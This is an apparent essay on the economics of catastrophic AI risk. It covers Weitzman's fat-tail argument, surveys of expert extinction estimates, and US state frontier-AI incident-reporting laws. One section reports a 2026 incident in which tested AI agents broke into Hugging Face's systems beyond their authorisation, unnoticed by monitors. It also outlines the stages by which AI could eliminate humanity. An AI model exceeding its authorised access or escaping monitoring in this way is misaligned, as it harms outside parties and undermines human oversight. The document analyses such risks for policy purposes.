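With the same 0.5 percent chance, the share of consumption is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000. Weitzman thought economists could hope to know λ only to within about a factor of ten. His example therefore supports paying anything from a third of consumption to nearly all of it, even though every number in the calculation is finite.

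Weitzman concluded that economists should not present a cost-benefit estimate for such a problem as accurate and objective, or even approximately so. They should tell policymakers that the estimate might be "arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on what the economists assumed about extreme damage, how fat the tail is and where to cut it off. He still wanted them to do the analysis. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) takes a position between abandoning the method and treating catastrophe as just another known input. He recommends that economists try many assumptions and respect any conclusion that holds across them.

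### Whether anyone has such preferences

Nordhaus mainly objects to how Weitzman values consumption near zero. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With a utility function like Weitzman's, and no floor, society should pay even if the chance of destruction is one in 10 billion, or 10 to the power −1,000,000. Nordhaus calls this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

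In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), the economist Robert Pindyck also argues that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have an upper bound. With a bound, a fat tail no longer implies that society should give up almost everything, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, if greenhouse gases stabilise at 800 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 42 percent under Weitzman's normal curve and 38 percent under his fat-tailed one. For at least 10°C, the chances are 0.64 percent and 4.8 percent. Someone who thinks 5°C is already about as bad as warming can get should therefore worry more about the normal curve.

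Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds objections to the utility function more convincing than objections to the fat tail. He shows that a more general family of utility functions gives finite answers even with fat tails, and that for plausible settings these answers are not very sensitive to the extremes. But replacing the function leaves open how a society should value a catastrophe. When Millner combines the preferences of different people, social welfare can fall without limit even though no individual's utility does, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total even if they are a vanishingly small part of the population. He adds that the usual welfare functions ignore changes in population, which a catastrophe would certainly cause. He proposes critical-level utilitarianism instead, which counts an additional life as a gain only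 if its quality exceeds a set level, and which gives catastrophes less weight in the total.

Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his climate models, so if it gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models also depend on a doubtful assumption about extremes. That is a fair criticism of the models, but it doesn't justify the infinite price. The critics are right that few people would accept the asteroid bargain, and a theory that requires them to accept it should not set policy. A bound makes the answer finite, but someone still has to choose the bound. With Weitzman's floor, which is one such bound, the share of consumption worth paying still ranged from 33 to 98 percent.

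### Whether the uncertainty has a bound

Another way to avoid the infinite result is to put a finite upper limit on the uncertain parameter s. Nordhaus credits Costello and three co-authors, in *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), with a rigorous proof that this works. Such a limit might come from physics. Weitzman's model also assumes that scientists learn about the climate only by sampling. Nordhaus objects that they also use theory, expert opinion and several kinds of data, which could rule out extreme values before anyone observes them.

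Nordhaus proposed an upper limit for climate sensitivity based on about 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core. In the core, temperature rises with carbon dioxide, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the simple relationship between them overstates how much warming the gas causes and therefore works well as an upper limit. After adjusting for stronger warming near the poles, Nordhaus got almost 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

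However, a ceiling on temperature does not put a ceiling on the loss. Weitzman extended a standard damage function, which economists had designed for small amounts of warming, to 10°C and got a loss of only 19 percent of output. Over two centuries, that is equivalent to reducing annual growth from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. He contrasted this with a heat stress study, which found that at 11 to 12°C more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could kill a person within about six hours at least once a year. Both the mild damage function and a catastrophic one are compatible with Nordhaus's ceiling. AI doesn't even have an equivalent of the ice core from which to derive a limit on the scale of harm.

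Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He examined 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. To test whether such declines are common enough to trigger the theorem, he used a simpler model in which the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^b. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite if b + 1 is greater than η. Using an exponent of about 3 from his data, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than people's behaviour normally suggests. His threshold appears to be one unit too high, because his formula uses the exponent of the density, but he estimated the exponent of the cumulative distribution. The corrected threshold is about 3,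 still above the value of 2 that Weitzman used.

The data are weakest for the largest declines, which matter most to the theorem. For declines of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75 that he considered too small because his periods overlap. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A ruined country can also receive foreign aid and trade with its neighbours, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined. The history of national disasters therefore gives little reason to expect losses from a global disaster to have a thin tail.

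### Whether an infinite price affects policy

Nordhaus noticed that Weitzman's theorem does not evaluate any policy. It gives the value of moving a little consumption into the future, but does not compare a carbon tax with doing nothing. If no policy could deflect the largest asteroids, the expected loss from asteroids might be unlimited and still have no bearing on what governments should do about them, so it would not count as exposure.

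Other economists, including Horowitz, Lange and Karp, argued that we can infer little about how much to spend in total from an infinite price for the first unit. In Millner's reconstruction of their argument, if people can move consumption into the future with certainty, moving even a modest amount guarantees that future consumption stays above zero. The next unit then has a finite price, and it is best to save less than everything.

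Millner does not think this rescues cost-benefit analysis, because no climate policy can guarantee a safe minimum. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so catastrophic warming remains possible under many policies. He therefore assumes that spending changes the odds of extreme warming but may not remove the tail. Suppose the probability density of warming T falls like T^(−g) at high temperatures, and consumption falls like T^(−γ). Expected welfare then has a finite value only if:

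g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

This condition fails once η exceeds 1.5 if g = 2, from a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity, and γ = 2, from Nordhaus's model. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman estimated, where γ is about 6.7, it fails once η exceeds 1.15. Nordhaus's model uses an η of 2, so his own assumptions produce the problem if the tail stays that fat no matter how much society spends, unless he adds a bound on temperature or utility. The result depends less on whether a model includes a policy than on whether the policy can thin the tail. It is therefore important to know how a measure affects the worst outcomes, since one that only prevents moderate accidents might leave them unchanged.

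### What survives without the infinity

By 2011, Weitzman was calling the infinity a "side show" that had distracted people from the real problem, which was that the answer depended on obscure choices about the tail. He illustrated this with a $10 million value of a statistical life, then about 200 years of average American income, and a fat-tailed curve that gave about a one in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming at 800 parts per million. If such warming meant the death of humanity, a simple calculation would value avoiding it at about ten years' income per person, or $500,000. Weitzman admitted that this calculation had serious flaws. Discounting would lower the figure, and accounting for the difference between one death and the end of humanity would raise it, perhaps considerably.

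The calculation is even less stable at a lower concentration. At 600 parts per million, the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.9 percent chance of warming of at least 10°C, which makes avoiding it worth $190,000 per person. The normal curve gives a chance of about one in 100,000, which makes avoiding it worth about $100 per person, even though the two curves agree on the median and on the 15 percent point. A government could not design a policy around a range of $100 to $190,000, so the estimate would be of little use even if critics were right to reject the infinite result.

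Weitzman argued that a policymaker unsure which of the two curves is correct should lean towards the fat-tailed one. If both are equally likely to be correct, the average value is about $95,000, almost all of it from the fat-tailed curve. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner who hears from one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and from an equally credible one that it is essential. The homeowner should not decide by flipping a coin, because going without insurance could cost much more than buying it needlessly.

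The comparison makes a good case for some protection, but averaging cannot determine how much. Adding an adviser with an even fatter tail could raise the average again, and one with a fat enough tail could dominate it even if that adviser were unlikely to be right. Someone therefore has to decide which models to give any weight, and that decision can affect the answer as much as the cap did in the first table.

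This instability does not discredit cost-benefit analysis in general. Weitzman thought that the overwhelming majority of real analyses had thin tails, because they dealt with projects that could not do global damage. An analysis of an incident-reporting rule that only prevents fraud would have thin tails for the same reason. Nordhaus found no proof of strong tail dominance in climate change, but he named "robotic enslavement" among the other dangers that might qualify. Weitzman had similarly listed runaway computers, but neither economist estimated a tail for AI.

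### Gains can have fat tails too

The first table would look the same if its figures were gains instead of losses. Suppose delaying a new AI model prevents one loss and forgoes one gain, each with an exponent of 0.5. If the analyst caps the loss at $10 trillion and the gain at $100 billion, the delay has an average net benefit of $180 billion. Swapping the caps turns this into a net cost of $180 billion. Using the same cap for both gives zero, but only because gains and losses are equally likely to be extreme in this example.

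Weitzman's utility function gives losses more weight than equal gains. At η = 2, even an unlimited increase in consumption adds only as much utility as halving consumption removes, so large gains can never produce an infinite result, as large losses can. That may be reasonable for extra income, which matters less to people who already have plenty. It is less convincing if AI's largest benefits would be cures for diseases, which would save lives as well as make society richer. A government estimate that simply adds up dollars counts a very large gain as much as an equally large loss.

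Remedies can also cause extreme harm. Weitzman wanted analysts to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the deep ocean. In his 2011 paper, he gives the example of buried carbon dioxide escaping. For an AI policy, the analyst has to consider the worst outcome both with and without the policy. If neither outcome has an accepted ceiling on losses, capping the losses on only one side can determine whether the estimated net benefit is positive or negative.

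## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Even if every party accepted the same cap on the worst loss, an analyst would still need to know how likely that loss is. Insurers usually estimate probabilities from past accidents, and sometimes price rare losses from written scenarios. No record of AI catastrophes exists, so officials have mostly had to rely on the opinions of researchers and forecasters, which vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists guesses of the chance of human extinction this century that range from 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

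### Three ways to justify a number

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these figures. They don't object to such forecasts as research. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability is not an adequate explanation unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it. They see only three ways to show this.

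Induction relies on a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which data it chooses. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a perfect reference class, and that AI is only an extreme case of this problem.

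Deducing a probability requires a trusted model of how the event would happen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has equations for technical progress and governance, which are the unknowns in AI. Some researchers have estimated when AI might match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but that comparison does not cover loss of control.

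That leaves subjective judgment, which a forecaster can defend only with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think no record could be long enough for this. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster has the higher score, a judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

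Those totals depend on how the test is set up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one question in 100 can expose the fault. A test of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of the events happens. The harder task is finding 300 events that resemble losing control of an advanced AI system. The argument about scoring therefore adds less than it seems to, and the case depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

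Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err upwards. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning about the opposite incentive on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users can safely predict survival because their points will be worthless if everybody dies. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, so they set aside the reasons for underestimation. That may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

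### What a range can settle

A government that rejects every estimate still has to choose. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* makes this point about regulators, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had a qualitative assessment and no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

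Officials who cannot defend a single probability can still work with a range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put it at 0.12 percent. The table spreads each probability evenly over 75 years and values the loss at $3.4 quadrillion, or $10 million for every American. It compares a rule costing $500 million a year with a policy costing $300 billion a year.

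| Group | Average chance per year | Share of the risk the $500 million rule must remove | Share the $300 billion policy must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.27 percent | 0.006 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Sceptical | 0.0016 percent | 0.9 percent | More than all of it |

Both groups should support the cheap rule if it would remove 1 percent of the risk, so they can debate its design without agreeing on the total risk. They can't set that disagreement aside for the expensive policy, because sceptics should reject it even if it works perfectly, while the concerned group should accept it if it removes one-thirtieth of the risk. The unreliability of the probabilities is therefore a serious objection to expensive policies but a much weaker one to cheap policies.

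Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar but stricter test: policies should suit a range of risk estimates and do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible. A $500 million rule that prevented no fraud or accidents would fail, although the sceptics' own figures might justify it. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could know that restrictions increase the risk without knowing its total size, but they would need evidence, which they left to a later essay.

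Growiec and Prettner model a planner who maximises human welfare and find that it is worth spending a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. How much a given amount of safety research would reduce that chance is a separate unknown.

### What forecasters and researchers say

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 169 experts and superforecasters took part between June and October and deliberated in four stages. The middle half of estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent among the AI experts and from roughly zero to 1 percent among the superforecasters.

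The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that emails people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It sent about 19,900 invitations, received replies from 10 percent of the addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find addresses.

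The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of its standing panel conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked panelists for the chance, in each of two scenarios, that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

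| Survey | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3 percent, superforecasters 0.38 percent |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5 percent |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI causes more than 10 percent of people to die, by 2100 | Experts 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 percent if it is rapid |

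For shorter periods, the panel's experts gave 0.08 percent by 2030 and 1 percent by 2050 with slow progress, and 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050 with rapid progress. An analyst who wants a single figure has to weight the scenarios by their probabilities, which the panel has not supplied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports 23 percent for the rapid scenario, but this is the panelists' estimate of what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out that this estimate is not a probability.

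*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practice continues. The bar for "catastrophic" was far lower, however, with a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as examples. Even so, these estimates are hard to reconcile with the 2026 panel's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be above 85 percent. The panel gave no more than a one in four chance that by 2031 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The risks overlap, and losses from something like unemployment can build up without any single event, but these factors probably do not explain the whole difference.

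*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models were probably repeating published polls of experts, so their answer adds no information, and a government that treated it as another opinion would count the same opinions twice.

### Whether the spread has narrowed

On near-term questions, the gap between experts and superforecasters has closed or reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, at an 80 percent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters also gave a 70 percent chance that an AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts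 gave a 62 percent chance.

Nothing similar is visible for the largest catastrophes. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 51 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more, including 26 percent who put it at 25 percent or more. Researchers inside the companies disagree at least as much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three statements from September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

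Forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and the death of a tenth of humanity are different events, and the odds a forecaster gives each one may depend on whether the period is ten years, a century or unlimited. Differences in wording can also change forecasts on nearly the same topic. In the 2024 round, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between similar questions in an earlier round.

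The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. On a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers, their median probability of extinction or disempowerment before the event was near 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. AI Impacts defends its method and, in its *FAQ*, blames misconceptions for the researcher survey's poor reputation in some quarters. With a response rate of 10 percent, however, that survey could have a similar bias, and nobody has established in which direction.

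More discussion would not remove all of the disagreement. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disputes to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Growiec and Prettner cite Field's finding that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even if experts agreed, they would still be uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in forecasts, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty.

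Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments will do, which matters more for policy than the differences above. Some of the 2026 panelists thought a catastrophe on that scale unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. Their low estimates already include regulation, so citing them as a reason not to regulate would be circular. Williams's 70 percent estimate excludes regulation. Neither kind of estimate shows how much a rule would lower the risk, which a cost-benefit estimate requires. The survey of 272 experts came closest to eliciting that number, with a second scenario in which governments and companies take practical precautions. In that scenario, the number of risks above 10 percent fell from 18 to five. This suggests the experts think precautions would help, but it doesn't show how much they would help or which ones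 would be effective.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

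P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument that the probability is one in a billion has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is about one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possible flaw.

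One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can be wrong in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Calculation errors happen even when lives depend on the result; hospitals get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases.

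For most estimates, an unknown error could just as well make the true risk lower as higher, but a figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If it also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only once in a million cases, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion.

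Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and one group used this fact to derive upper limits on the risk. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects that an upper limit is not an estimate, and that these limits were not small for an event that would kill everyone. A limit of one in 50 million, which another group offered as reassurance, allows up to 120 expected deaths, or an expected loss of $1.2 billion at $10 million a life. The first group's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths, or $600 billion. That group had originally said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left a comfortable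 margin of error, but it withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. It still considered the theoretical arguments against strangelets sufficient by themselves.

Even a much smaller estimate does not establish that the total risk is that small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10 to the power −40 that a later collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is so much greater that this figure barely affects the total probability of disaster.

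For AI, the correction matters most to people who think the risk is negligible. It barely changes an estimate of 10 percent if the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000. But suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 percent sees a one in 20 chance that the concerned group is right to put it at 20 percent. The sceptic's overall figure should then be 1.1 percent, nine times higher, unless the original estimate already included that doubt. Someone whose estimate is 20 percent, but who thinks the sceptics have an even chance of being right, should likewise come down to about 10 percent.

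This method does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the estimates, because no model can be used to calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. In the one-in-a-billion example, nearly all of the total risk is the product of two guesses. If the risk in the flawed case were one in 10 instead of one in 1,000, the total would be one in 10,000. The calculation can show that a claim of near-zero risk is overconfident, but it cannot provide a reliable estimate of the risk.

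### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know about the break-in as it happened, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700. The agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, which until then had been mostly a prediction.

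Such incidents bear on one part of a simple calculation:

Hazard rate = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and a precursor is an event that could be an early stage of one. Developers can now count precursors, but they need to do so carefully. METR, a research group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, found that the test involved about 1,200 agents. Because the agents communicated and worked together, the 700 breakouts are statistically closer to one incident than to 700, and they don't show that an agent breaks out 700 times in 1,200.

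Past incidents have not provided a measurement of the other factor, the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. If ten precursors have occurred and none became a catastrophe, that chance could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless precursors. Like the limits from the Moon, these are upper bounds, not estimates. They also assume that future agents will be no more capable than the ones in the record, which is unlikely.

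*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the stages between a failure and the end of humanity. An AI system has to follow a hazardous course and cause real damage, the damage has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, civilisation has to suffer a catastrophe, and recovery has to fail. The paper requires separate evidence for each transition and gives no overall probability. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that agents can do real damage to an outside company, and some evidence that monitoring can miss them. It is not evidence that the damage would spread worldwide or defeat every attempt to stop it. Small differences in the probabilities assigned to those later stages have large effects on the overall probability. If six transitions each have an even chance, the overall probability is one in 64, but if each has a one in 10 chance, it is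 one in a million.

Someone can still learn from an incident without measuring every stage. If a break-in is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, observing one doubles the odds of catastrophe. A sceptic at 0.12 percent moves to 0.24 percent, and a concerned expert at 20 percent moves to 33 percent. Both have taken the evidence into account, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 100. They may also disagree about whether the break-in doubles the odds, since careless testing could produce break-ins in either world. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, offers a way to settle that in advance. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about events that would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk, so that people commit to an interpretation before they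 know the outcome.

The main surveys cannot show whether the incidents changed expert opinion. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished a month before the breach. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, in which 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll measured plausibility rather than probability, and it has no earlier round for comparison. According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

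Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The same could be true of break-ins by AI agents. If developers reported every case, along with how many tests they had run and how long it took to stop the agents, forecasters could predict next year's figures and check their predictions against the results. A regulator could then learn whether a safeguard reduces break-ins, but the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe would remain a matter of judgment.

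## Disclosure, audits and liability for ordinary harms

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, although California's requirement, the oldest, leaves out many break-ins. These laws should be easier to judge than most AI policies because they require documents and inspections but leave developers free to release their models. Their direct costs are small. Their benefits are harder to establish, partly because the laws target disasters and don't cover most of the ordinary harms that insurers and courts can price.

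### What the three laws require

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. They cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based. Developers must publish transparency reports and a safety framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

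The Illinois law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report an incident within 72 hours of identifying it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill passed in May, so it takes effect the following January unless its text sets another date. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

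Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. Mondaq calls this the first audit requirement for large frontier developers, but WTOP News reports that New York already required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also required audits (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025), but the final law does not.

Before passing the bill, California's legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer may therefore have nothing to report if its staff stop an escaped agent before it does any damage, although near misses like this are the incidents forecasters most need to count. Legislators also dropped a requirement that developers publish risk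 assessments of models they use only internally. Developers instead give confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The New Republic reports that California defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. WTOP News gives the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million, probably a mistake for $1 billion, since legislators modelled the bill on California's. If a life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths are a loss of $500 million. Losses of this size are on the scale of a large accident rather than a national or global disaster, and most parties could agree on how to value them. They are also far larger than the loss from a typical fraud or faulty answer, so a thousand unconnected frauds of $10,000 each could go unreported.

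All three laws have so far survived federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold federal grants. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found no indication that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money.

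Congress may replace the state laws instead. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would impose federal duties instead, including an audit every six months. That same week, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes as the strongest federal proposal yet.

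California is still working out how to apply its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists basic choices the state faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

### What compliance costs

The clearest published figure is for public spending. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would oversee the audits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Only part of this should count towards what the audit and disclosure rules would cost, because the office already exists and has other work.

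A developer's own costs are mainly salaries and audit fees. Suppose complying takes 20 full-time employees at $400,000 each and an annual audit at $2 million, or $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. Six companies would spend a total of $60 million a year, or $72 million with two audits a year each. These inputs are illustrative, but even if the true cost were three times as high, a company just above the threshold would spend only 6 percent of its revenue.

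Developers would do some of this work anyway. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, released a voluntary framework that fits all three laws. Illinois acted after California, so the audit is the main new cost of its law, at $2 million of the $10 million in the example, and must also provide most of the law's added benefit.

Fines are transfers, so they do not count as a cost, but they affect how many developers comply. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is a tenth of the yearly compliance cost in the example, so a developer that cared only about fines might prefer to break the law. The federal draft allows up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year.

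Critics worry more about indirect costs, and the cost of delay could most easily exceed the direct costs. Suppose that each year's new models add $50 billion a year to the value that users get from AI. Releasing them one day late would then cost about $137 million, more than twice what the six companies spend on compliance. The state laws impose no waiting period, but a developer that must finish a report before a release could have to delay the release until the report is done. If staff write the report while engineers finish testing, there may be no delay. The estimate depends more on whether the delay is zero or three days than on the size of the compliance department, and developers could record the length of the delay.

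The revenue threshold protects new companies at first. The computing threshold protects them less over time, as more models exceed it. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, total per-model costs would rise almost sevenfold, faster than total per-company costs.

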